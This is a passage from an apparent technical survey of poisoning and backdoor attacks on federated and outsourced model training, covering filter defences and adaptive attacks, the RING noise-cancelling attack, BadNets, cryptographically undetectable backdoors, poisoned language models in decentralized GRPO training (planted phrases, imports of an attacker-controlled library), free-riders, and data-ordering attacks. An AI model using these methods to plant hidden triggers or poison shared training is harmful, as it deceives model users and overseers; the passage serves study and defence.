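so the malicious update's total squared distance from the honest ones is no greater than that of the most isolated honest client. In the example, ū is 1.25 and the largest distance between honest updates is 4, from −1 to 3. Both limits allow γ = 2.25, so the attacker submits −1. That is also client three's honest update, and no filter that looks only at the submitted values could reject one and keep the other.

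These attacks aim to spoil the model's accuracy. To hide a backdoor in a similar way, the attacker can train on a combined loss, which Hu and colleagues write as

(1 − α) · L_class + α · L_cosine

The first term measures error on the attacker's training data, including the backdoor, and the second penalises updates that point in an unusual direction. A larger α makes the attack stealthier but weaker.

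The FAROS defence adjusts its sensitivity in response to the attacker's choice. The server scales the updates to a common size and raises every parameter's value to a power φ, keeping its sign. With φ = 2, values of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so a fourfold difference becomes sixteenfold. The server uses a high φ when the updates all look alike, which might mean that an attacker is hiding, and a φ close to 1 when they vary widely. It then finds a core group of clients with the most similar updates and keeps the updates closest to that group's average.

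In simulations with 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, FAROS reduced the success rate of a rare-input backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 64 per cent to 2.7 or 4.7 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Multi-Krum reduced it only to 57 per cent. Against an attack that keeps the backdoored model close to the shared one, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. All three attacks in these tests predate FAROS, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows its rule and designs updates to get past it.

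### Attackers who know the defence

Fenaux and colleagues put seven other defences through that kind of test. Their attacker knows the server's rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before submitting its own. To beat Krum, it starts with the malicious update w_m that it would like the server to apply and the average honest update w_b, and submits a mixture:

w' = α · w_m + (1 − α) · w_b

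The attacker simulates the server's calculation up to ten times to find the largest α for which Krum still selects the mixture. One malicious client can be enough because Krum applies the update it selects without averaging it with honest ones. If the server limits the size of updates, the attacker scales its update to the maximum length.

The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break each defence. They then added a repair step, in which the server trains the combined model further on 2,000 clean pictures, 4 per cent of the training data. The table gives the results for five of the defences. In median-of-means, the server averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages. In Multi-Metrics, it combines three measures of distance and keeps the most typical 30 per cent of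 updates.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Success rate | Needed after adding repair | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% |

One malicious client could overcome the repair step when it was used alone. Fenaux and colleagues offer a conjecture about why combining it with a filter works, based on δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters stop attacks with δ above a threshold δ₁, and further training removes backdoors with δ below a threshold δ₂. An attack can succeed if its δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁, so the defence has no gap if δ₂ ≥ δ₁. The three combinations that withstood 8 malicious clients support the conjecture.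 They also held on handwritten digits and when clients had different mixtures of pictures.

This is the most encouraging recent result for filtering, but it has limits. The researchers count a defence as successful if the attack succeeds less than 50 per cent of the time, so Multi-Metrics counts as unbroken even though the attacker could still control more than a third of triggered pictures. The three combinations also had accuracies of 75 to 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for an undefended model. The server also needs clean, representative data. The researchers tested the combinations with the attacks designed for the filters. They argue that an optimal attack on the filter is also optimal against the combination, but they do not prove that their attacks are optimal.

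### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

All these filters except the repair step work on individual updates. Secure aggregation deliberately hides those from the server, so the server cannot sort them, measure the distances between them or compare their directions. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy and filtering conflict, because filters need to tell apart the client contributions that privacy methods try to make indistinguishable.

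One way round this is to filter the updates while they remain hidden. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the update, and sends one to each of two servers. The servers use a protocol to compute on the hidden values together, and the values stay hidden as long as the servers do not collude. Adding hidden numbers takes little computation, but each multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and measuring the distance between two updates takes about one multiplication per parameter.

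Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, report that a private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds of server time, about four hours, for a single round with 32 clients training ResNet-18, a common image classifier with roughly 11 million parameters. Computing the distance between every pair of client updates, 496 pairs in all, takes more than five billion multiplications. A private median would avoid computing these distances but would need many comparisons of hidden numbers, which take even more computation.

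Their own system, ABBR, first compresses each update into a much shorter list of numbers. Both servers generate the same public random matrix and apply it to their shares, which requires no communication. They then measure distances between the short lists, so the number of secure multiplications grows with n² log n instead of n² times the number of parameters. Because the distances are approximate, a malicious update may pass the filter, so ABBR also limits the size of the updates that pass.

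Other designs save work by weakening privacy. In ShieldFL, two servers mask the clients' encrypted gradients with random noise before comparing them, but they use the same noise for every client. For instance, if the masked values for three clients were 9, 8 and 6, and the first client knew its own value was 2, it could work out that the mask was 7 and the others' values were 1 and −1. Wu and colleagues show that a single malicious client could use this flaw to recover everyone else's gradients.

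A limit on update size is easier to combine with secure aggregation, since each client can prove in zero knowledge that its hidden update is small enough. But as the table shows, an attacker who knows the limit can craft a malicious update that stays within it.

### Privacy noise as a disguise

Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the updates, which may disclose something about the data. Some federations therefore use differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change what others see. In the version Li and colleagues study, each client caps the size of the gradient from each example and adds random noise to the result. A smaller privacy budget, written ε, gives stronger protection but requires clients to add more noise.

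As earlier research suggested, this noise also weakens backdoors, but it makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart. If an attacker adds the noise, the backdoor is weakened, and if the attacker leaves it out, the update is conspicuous. The RING attack by Li and colleagues avoids both problems by having malicious clients add noise that cancels out.

Suppose four malicious clients each want to submit −2. They draw the random numbers 5, −3, 4 and 2, whose average is 2, and subtract that average from each to get 3, −5, 2 and 0, which sum to zero. They add these to their updates and submit 1, −7, 0 and −2. The submissions look noisy, but their total is still −8. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way.

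The researchers tested RING on three image datasets and one of tweets, with 120 clients, 30 per round and a fifth of them malicious. Against six defences, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, RING's average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Attacks with ordinary noise averaged 57.5 per cent, and attacks without noise averaged 51.9 per cent. Against FLAME on handwritten digits, RING succeeded almost every time, while the attack without noise succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

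RING needs several malicious clients in the same round. If there are only two, their noise values are exact opposites, which some filters can detect; one defence, MESAS, reduced the attack's success rate to 4 per cent. Weak privacy noise also hides the attack less well. At ε = 10, the success rate on handwritten digits fell to between 11 and 14 per cent against three of the six defences. When the server chose clients at random, RING still succeeded at least 81 per cent of the time with a tenth of the clients malicious, but it was less reliable with a twentieth.

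If the server adds its own noise after combining the updates, the attackers cannot cancel it. In one test this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 42 per cent, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 88 to 11 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

### How serious is the threat in practice?

Shejwalkar, who had helped design Min-Max and Min-Sum, later argued with colleagues in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that malicious clients in realistic proportions do little harm to production systems, even when the defences are simple and need little computation. The argument concerns large federations in which an attacker controls a tiny proportion of clients, and it focuses on attacks that reduce the model's overall accuracy.

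For federations of phones, these are reasonable assumptions. Even one malicious client in 20, the smallest share in the *Hammer and Anvil* tests, would mean 50,000 compromised phones in a federation of a million. The attacker in those tests also sees all the honest updates in advance, which a compromised phone could not do. Fenaux and colleagues justify this as a worst case, as is traditional in cryptography, because a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones. But a defence that fails their test might still stop a realistic attack. Dao and colleagues' benchmark gives the sceptics some support, since a simple limit on the size of updates almost eliminated model replacement.

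The case is weaker for backdoors, which need not affect overall accuracy. Rare-input and Neurotoxin backdoors worked in tests where 1 per cent or less of participants were malicious, and Neurotoxin worked even with a limit on the size of updates. In a large federation, however, an attacker would struggle to have its phones selected often enough.

When the clients are organisations, by contrast, one malicious client in 20 is realistic, but the clients know one another. All the practitioners Kuo and colleagues interviewed said their projects ran within established relationships under legal contracts. These contracts cover the training protocol, the data each client should provide, the use of the model and the penalties for violations. Some interviewees considered techniques such as differential privacy unnecessary for their purposes.

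The interviews show what organisations rely on, not whether their models would withstand an attack. Kuo and colleagues say that contracts add no defence against attacks, although they provide legal recourse for victims and enough confidence to collaborate. A contract is also little help if an outsider has broken into an honest hospital's computers. To enforce a penalty, someone must first notice the backdoor and trace it to a client, which is much harder if secure aggregation has left the server with no record of which client sent which update.

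## How can a hired trainer hide a backdoor or return a forged result?

A hired trainer controls the whole training run, so it doesn't need the tricks that get a malicious update past averaging and filters. The customer usually tests the finished model's accuracy on examples the trainer has never seen. But the trainer can plant a backdoor that barely changes this accuracy, or skip some of the work and deliver a model that still passes the test.

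### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented backdoors as a risk of outsourced training. In its scenario, the customer chooses the network's architecture, and the trainer is free to choose everything else as long as the model reaches an agreed accuracy on the customer's own test examples.

A trainer who can choose the architecture could add a second network that detects a trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues tested whether the customer's own network could learn both tasks. They first used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ways to make one digit pass for another, they added copies of some training pictures with this pixel and a false label, then retrained the network. The error rate on ordinary pictures never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above the honestly trained network's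 0.5 per cent. On pictures with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

The next experiment used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The triggers were images about the size of a Post-it note, stuck on the sign, and the attacker wanted the model to read a stop sign with a trigger as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Average accuracy without trigger | Accuracy on speed-limit signs without trigger | Attack success rate on stop signs |
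|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy stayed close to the honest model's, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A customer with an honest model for comparison might have noticed this, but customers who outsource their training seldom have one.

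Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

The backdoor still had some effect after a new owner adapted the model to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers. The trigger lowered accuracy on those signs from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent. For a network adapted from the honest model, the trigger lowered accuracy much less, from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. The attacker could strengthen the effect by finding the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20. Accuracy with the trigger then fell to 45.1 per cent, but accuracy without it also fell, to 68.3 per cent.

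These dedicated neurons are also a weakness, because a defender can look for them. Researchers have since proposed many ways to detect backdoors and to evade detection.

### A signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a trainer could hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking modern cryptography. They imagine a bank that hires a trainer to build a loan-approval model. The trainer then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

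They define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The malicious training program returns a model h̃, which answers +1 or −1, and a secret key. The activation program uses the key to turn any input x into a similar input x' for which h̃(x') = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for an examiner who has every weight.

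The simplest of their backdoors uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input's bits into groups and secretly decides whether each group should contain an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the input is 10 11 00 and the secret pattern is odd, odd, even. The groups contain one, two and zero ones, so changing a single bit in the second group completes the pattern, and the attacker can then choose the network's answer. With n groups, the attacker has to change at most n bits, but an ordinary input matches the pattern by chance only once in 2^n times. With 128 groups, a test on a million examples would have about 3 chances in 10^33 of setting off the backdoor.

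Anyone who reads the network can find this pattern, however, and so can anyone who collects enough triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The trainer treats the input as a message w, one bit y and a space σ for a signature, and builds the model

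h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets y to 0 for the answer +1 or to 1 for −1, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. A photograph can easily hold these changes in the least significant bits of its pixels, but a short loan form may not have enough room for them.

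Without the private key, an examiner cannot find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, because each message needs its own signature.

This construction is black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. An examiner who reads the weights may recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, but would not learn the private key from it. The trainer also has to add that part to the network, and Gu's customer, who chose the architecture, could reject the change.

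Further training might seem an obvious remedy, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can make any network immune to it. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so the vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent changes nothing. (A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably find this suspicious.)

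### Random numbers with a secret pattern

Their other main construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which training adjusts only the last layer of the network. The model has the form

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)))

The trainer draws the vectors g_i at random from a normal distribution and the numbers b_i at random between 0 and 1. It then trains the weights w_i on the customer's data.

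A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, so that every product g_i · s is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Otherwise it follows the agreed procedure. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. This shifts the angle in every cosine by some number of full turns plus almost exactly half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Since every term in the sum changes sign, the answer does too.

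Suppose the input is x = (1, 0.4), with s = (0, 2), g = (0.3, 0.75) and b = 0.1. Then g · s is 1.5, as the attacker requires. For the original input, g · x + b is 0.7, and the cosine of 0.7 turns is −0.31. Adding s gives x' = (1, 2.4), for which g · x' + b is 2.2, and the cosine of 2.2 turns is 0.31. In a model with a large number d of inputs, s can be much less conspicuous because it needs to change only about d^ε of them, where the attacker can fix ε at any value above zero.

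Anyone who does not know s will see vectors that look normally distributed, even if they have the training data and all the random numbers. A program that could tell the difference could also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor, based on a different hardness assumption, for another type of network with one hidden layer.

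Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because triggered inputs are too rare to turn up. Robustness tests miss it too. Even if honest training guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter the answer, no efficient test could distinguish the honest model from a backdoored one in which every input has a small change that alters the answer.

A trainer that tampers only with the random numbers still runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so a proof that it did so would also have to cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, the trainer could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. They add that these measures help only a customer who is hiring computing power alone. It is much harder to know what to verify when the trainer also provides the expertise.

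The attack has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one triggered input x' and its original x can recover the key, which is x' − x. Most neural networks also train all their layers, which might destroy a pattern planted in the initial random numbers. The paper presents its result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive training of all the layers.

### What a data supplier cannot hide

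A hired trainer can plant these backdoors because it controls the weights and random numbers. A data supplier controls neither, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned labels alone cannot achieve the same secrecy.

Suppose a rule V decides whether an input is a trigger, and training on m examples labelled according to V produces a model that follows it. A defender with m equally good examples could run the same training and also get a model that follows V, so an attacker who installs V this way cannot keep it out of the defender's reach. If V is too hard to learn from examples, ordinary training will not install it.

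Kaneko tested backdoors in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was a single secret position. Neither did better than chance when recovering the rule required solving a problem from lattice cryptography.

The theorem helps defenders only if they have as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko acknowledges that finding those inputs may be the hard part. It covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Still, it gives a customer a reason to verify the weights and random numbers even when nobody can vouch for the labels, because a trainer who can cheat only through labels can't plant the strongest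 kind of backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues' first suggestion in 2022 was to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This can stop a small trigger from working, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger one.

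*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more reliable method, borrowed from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find 20 + 30 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result will almost certainly give the correct sum.

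The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity with a linear formula. Suppose the customer wants a prediction for the input 10 but fears that the trainer has tampered with it. The customer queries the model at 2 and 5 and gets 8 and 17. The straight line through these points gives 32 at 10, regardless of the model's output there. With many input variables, the customer picks two random points on a line through the input it cares about, repeats this with other lines, and takes the median of the predictions. The trainer can corrupt the outputs for a few chosen inputs but not for most, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

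This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs. But extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version, for a model with n inputs, the suspect model's answers must be 20n times as accurate as the prediction the customer wants, or 20,000 times for 1,000 inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this factor when the noise in the true data is harmless. They also extend the method to polynomials, where the factor is much larger.

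A customer can clean a whole model if the correct answers follow certain kinds of yes-or-no rules, such as a shallow decision tree. The customer queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses its own clean examples to calculate how much weight to give each one. The resulting model is practically independent of anything the trainer hid.

All these guarantees require the customer to know that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of the simple rules, and that the inputs are spread evenly over their range. Photographs of traffic signs meet neither condition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can help in general. If the correct answers have no structure, questioning the suspect model helps no more than collecting about the same number of fresh labelled examples, which the customer could use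 to train its own model. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

### Free-riders

A client can also free-ride without copying another client's update. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) starts with a client that submits random numbers as its update. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes a client that does even less work and returns the shared model unchanged. If the fourth client in the earlier example returns the 10 it received, its update is zero instead of 2, and the new shared model is 10.5 instead of 11.

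A server can easily spot an update of exactly zero, so free-riders may disguise it with random noise. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* describes how a bank with no data could do this to obtain a loan-assessment model built on other banks' records. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes free-riders who instead subtract one earlier shared model from the next and submit the difference. If a weight in the shared model rose from 9.2 to 10 in the previous round, the free-rider submits 0.8 for it, which resembles an honest client's update because it is an average of honest updates.

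Fraboni and colleagues prove that training with free-riders can still converge to the model that the honest clients would have produced. The shared model's accuracy may therefore be no help in detecting free-riders. Free-riding still harms the honest clients, because a competitor that contributes no data acquires a model that may be commercially valuable. Noise can do more harm, and the 2025 survey warns that it may reduce the model's accuracy.

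A client can also train on a small dataset and claim to have used a large one, as *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) mentions. This especially benefits the client if the server weights clients in proportion to the data they report. Suppose three honest clients have 10,000 examples each and a fourth has 100. The fourth client's proper weight is about a third of one per cent, but by claiming 10,000 examples it gets a quarter of the influence, and perhaps a quarter of the reward.

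### Skipped steps and false accuracy figures

An invented accuracy figure is the riskiest lie for a hired trainer because the customer can test it. Suppose the trainer claims 95 per cent accuracy for a model that achieves 90. On 1,000 new examples, the model will get about 900 right, give or take 20, so the customer will see that the claim is implausible. Goldwasser and colleagues expect the bank in their example to have little trouble with this check. The customer needs labelled examples that resemble the inputs the model will receive in use and that the trainer has not seen, since the trainer could otherwise train on them.

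The same check reveals little about how much work the trainer did. If accuracy stops improving after 60 of the 100 epochs in the contract, a trainer can stop there, charge for all 100 and deliver a model that passes. It can also leave out data. If one customer in 100 belongs to a group that the trainer dropped, a model that is wrong about all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. The trainer might support its bill with a forged training record.

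### Strangers on an open network

Some projects train language models on computers that belong to many people and are connected over the internet. If these participants exchange gradients, they face the same attacks as a federation. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) look at networks whose participants exchange only text. Two of the three work at Gensyn, a company that develops such networks.

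The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which improves a model by rewarding its better answers:

1. Each participant uses its copy of the model to write answers to questions, for example in mathematics.
2. The participants share their answers.
3. Each participant scores every answer with an automatic rule, usually 1 if the result and the format are correct and 0 otherwise.
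4. Each participant trains its copy to make the better answers more likely.

The last step weights each answer to a question by its advantage, (r_i − μ)/σ, where r_i is the score of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question. If 4 of 12 answers are correct, μ is 0.33 and σ is 0.47, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. Training applies the same advantage to every word of an answer.

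An attacker can therefore write a correct answer and add any text to the reasoning. In one test, the attacker began its solutions with the phrase "All hail to the thief". The phrase did not affect the score, and the other participants' models learned it along with the mathematics.

An attacker that supplies all 12 answers to a question should not make them all correct, because their rewards would then all equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest making half of the answers poisoned and correct and the other half gibberish, which gives the poisoned answers an advantage of 1.

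They tested the attacks on small models with 1.5 billion parameters. There were four participants, one of them malicious, and each question had 12 answers. Within 40 training steps, the honest participants' models were using the "thief" phrase almost every time. Another attack taught the models that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5, with a success rate of about 90 per cent. In a programming task, the attacker taught the models to import a software library under its control, and they did so more than half the time. The attacker could keep such a library harmless until people were using the model, then add malicious code. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the models' answers, which would make them more expensive to run.

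These were controlled experiments on a fast cluster, in which the attacker supplied a quarter of the answers. Blagoev and colleagues say that the attacker's share of the answers matters rather than the number of participants. On a network that anyone can join, an attacker might reach that share by registering many machines.

Most of the poisoned answers are forged results, because the attacker passes off edited text as the model's output. One of the paper's two defences exploits this by having each participant calculate how probable the words of a submitted answer are under its own model, and reject answers that the model would hardly ever produce. This works best when everyone has the same model. The other defence uses another language model to judge the answers. According to Blagoev and colleagues, the defences stopped up to 100 per cent of the attacks that inserted phrases, false sums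 or code.

Neither defence stopped the attack that makes answers longer. The attacker asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the best-scoring answers. The model had written every word, so there was no forgery to detect. Blagoev and colleagues see no practical way to tell these answers from honest long ones, except by setting a maximum length for each task.

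## Why does proof of honest execution not rule out poisoning?

If every hired trainer and federated client could prove, without overhead, that it had run the agreed training on the data it declared, the recipient could reject scaled updates, edited weights and training that skipped steps. It would still accept a model trained on mislabelled stop signs, because the proof does not show that the data were any good.

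### The statement behind a proof of training

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write out the statement for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds models from decision trees. The prover publishes a commitment C_D to its dataset and a commitment C_M to its model. In a general form that allows for random choices during training, it then proves that it knows a dataset D, a model M and random numbers r, s and t such that

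C_D = Com(D; s)

C_M = Com(M; t)

M = Train(D, r)

Com is the commitment function, and s and t are the random numbers that hide the committed values. Train is the agreed training program, including the starting model, the architecture, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The random numbers r determine details such as the order of the examples. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) counts r as part of the dataset, but writing it separately makes it easier to ask who chooses it.

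Suppose a model with one parameter predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The parameter starts at 10, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next record. With records of 12 and 14 days, it moves to 11 and then to 12.5. If somebody changes the 14 to 40, it moves to 11 and then to 25.5. A trainer that commits to the records 12 and 40 and to the model 25.5 satisfies all three equations, but it would not satisfy them if it returned 30 for the same records.

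The same holds for any dataset D', however corrupt. The trainer computes M' = Train(D', r), commits to D' and M', and proves that the equation holds. Because it does hold, completeness requires the verifier to accept the proof. Zero knowledge also prevents the verifier from seeing the 40 and asking about it.

A designer can add a condition on D, for example that no hospital stay exceeds 30 days. Melissaris and colleagues suggest proving that the data came from approved sources or contain no copyrighted material, and say that such proofs prevent a provider from manipulating its data arbitrarily. But a program must be able to check the condition. To prove that every photograph of a stop sign is labelled correctly, the designer would need a program that recognises stop signs, which is what the training was supposed to produce.

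Specialists acknowledge this limit. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, writes that verified training does not in itself prevent poisoning, and that someone must still check the data. Korneev and Ramon exclude from their survey methods that verify only data provenance, and they also exclude filters for unusual updates because an unusual value may be genuine. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, assume that the committed dataset is authentic, which they describe as consistent with existing literature on proofs of training.

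### Which attacks a proof stops

The table shows how the three equations apply to the attacks described so far, assuming that the proof is sound and that Train specifies every setting.

| Attack | Does a proof of training stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled update | Yes | Train does not multiply its result |
| Edited weights | Yes | The model no longer equals Train(D, r) |
| Made-up or copied update | Yes | The free-rider knows no data that would produce it |
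| Skipped steps, extra epochs, altered loss or gradients | Yes | Train fixes the procedure |
| Extra network component that checks signatures | Yes | Train fixes the architecture |
| Leaving out some of the customer's data | If the customer makes the commitment to the data | The trainer must then use all of them |
| False accuracy figure | Only with a further proof about the test | The equations do not mention accuracy |
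| Flipped labels | No | D may contain any labels |
| Stamped or split triggers | No | D may contain any pictures |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | No | The examples may even be genuine photographs |
| Honest training on junk data | No | D need not be useful |
| Manipulated batch order | Only if the verifier controls r | Any order may be a possible shuffle |
| Random numbers with a secret pattern | Only if the verifier controls r | The pattern is in r, not in the procedure |
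| Privacy noise that cancels out between attackers | Only if the verifier controls r | The noise is part of r |

Ruling out update poisoning makes some backdoors much harder to plant. In the Reddit experiments described earlier, an attacker that could not scale its updates needed at least fifty times as many clients as one that could. This restriction hinders backdoors on rare inputs less, because in the simplest version the malicious client already runs the prescribed training.

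A client may also be able to produce an extreme update by training honestly on extreme data. Suppose the shared hospital model is at 10 and a client trains for one step on a single record of −70 days. The model moves halfway, to −30, so the client's update is −40. The client can prove that it computed this update correctly. This is harder with photographs because pixel values have a fixed range, but a proof of training does not by itself limit the size of an update.

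Proof of honest execution forces free-riders to pay for computing, but they can still avoid paying to collect data. A bank with no loan records can no longer add some noise to the shared model and send it back. It can still invent 10,000 records, train on them as agreed and prove that it did. If the federation rewards clients by the size of their datasets, it can use the bank's commitment to its dataset to verify that there are 10,000 records, but not that they describe real loans.

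### What committing to the data achieves

In the hospital example, a trainer that committed to the records 12 and 14 before training cannot use 40 in the second step. If the customer supplied the data and computed the commitment itself, the trainer also cannot drop the records of the small group of customers whose absence an accuracy test would not detect.

In a federation, a client that must use the same committed dataset in every round cannot behave well for 50 rounds and then add poisoned examples. This requirement would also hinder the optimised triggers that did best in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, because the attacker there keeps adjusting its poisoned pictures to the current shared model. The attacker could still commit at the start to pictures with a fixed trigger. The requirement suits hospitals better than phones, which will probably take part only once and whose owners keep producing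 new data.

Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a commitment that covers the whole training run. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different data. The trainer computes fingerprints of the training examples, the order in which it used them, the initial weights, the random seeds and the training settings. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, which it signs. To show that one item is among a million, the trainer needs to reveal only about 20 other fingerprints.

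All this information determines the finished model, so the trainer cannot later claim to have used different data, at least if the verifier repeats the whole run. If an investigator finds a doctored record in the dataset, the signature ties the trainer to it. This helps assign blame afterwards but doesn't help find the record.

### Attacks that change only the order of the data

A trainer can harm a model or plant a backdoor even with clean data, by choosing the order of the records. In the hospital example, training on 12 and then 14 gave a model of 12.5. Training on 14 first moves the model from 10 to 12, and the second record leaves it there.

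Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain the effect with an approximation for one pass through the data:

θ_end ≈ θ − lr · Σ_j g_j + lr² · Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

θ is the starting model, lr is the learning rate and g_j is the gradient for batch j. H_j measures how that gradient changes as the parameters change. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. In the example, lr is 0.5, the gradients at the starting point are −2 for the record 12 and −4 for the record 14, and H is 1 for both. The first two terms give 10 + 3 = 13. If 12 comes first, the last term is 0.25 · (−2) = −0.5, which gives 12.5. If 14 comes first, the last term is 0.25 · (−4) = −1, which gives 12.

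The attacker in their experiments controls only the part of the system that feeds data to the training program, such as a disk or a piece of loading software. The trainer may therefore be a victim too. In the version that needs no access to the model, the attack works as follows:

1. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged, keeps a copy and uses them to train a smaller model of its own.
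2. It calculates the smaller model's error on each example or batch.
3. In later epochs, it sorts the data by that error, for example from lowest to highest, before passing them on.

Shumailov and colleagues either changed the order of whole batches or regrouped the examples into new batches. On CIFAR-10, an honestly trained model had a test accuracy of 90.5 per cent. Reordering whole batches reduced this to between 78 and 80 per cent. Regrouping the examples reduced it to between 26 and 31 per cent, and even those figures came from the first epoch, before the attack had started. In nearly all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing. However, reordering batches had almost no effect on a model that sorted news articles by topic.

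Even when the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, some models took more than 90 further epochs to recover.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with clean pictures by choosing ones that have a similar effect on the model to poisoned ones. The attacker stamps a trigger on some pictures, gives them the target label and calculates the gradient they would produce. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of unaltered, correctly labelled pictures and trains the model on the batch with the closest gradient. The trigger never appears in the training data, but the model's parameters change roughly as if it had. Three to five such batches were enough to backdoor most models.

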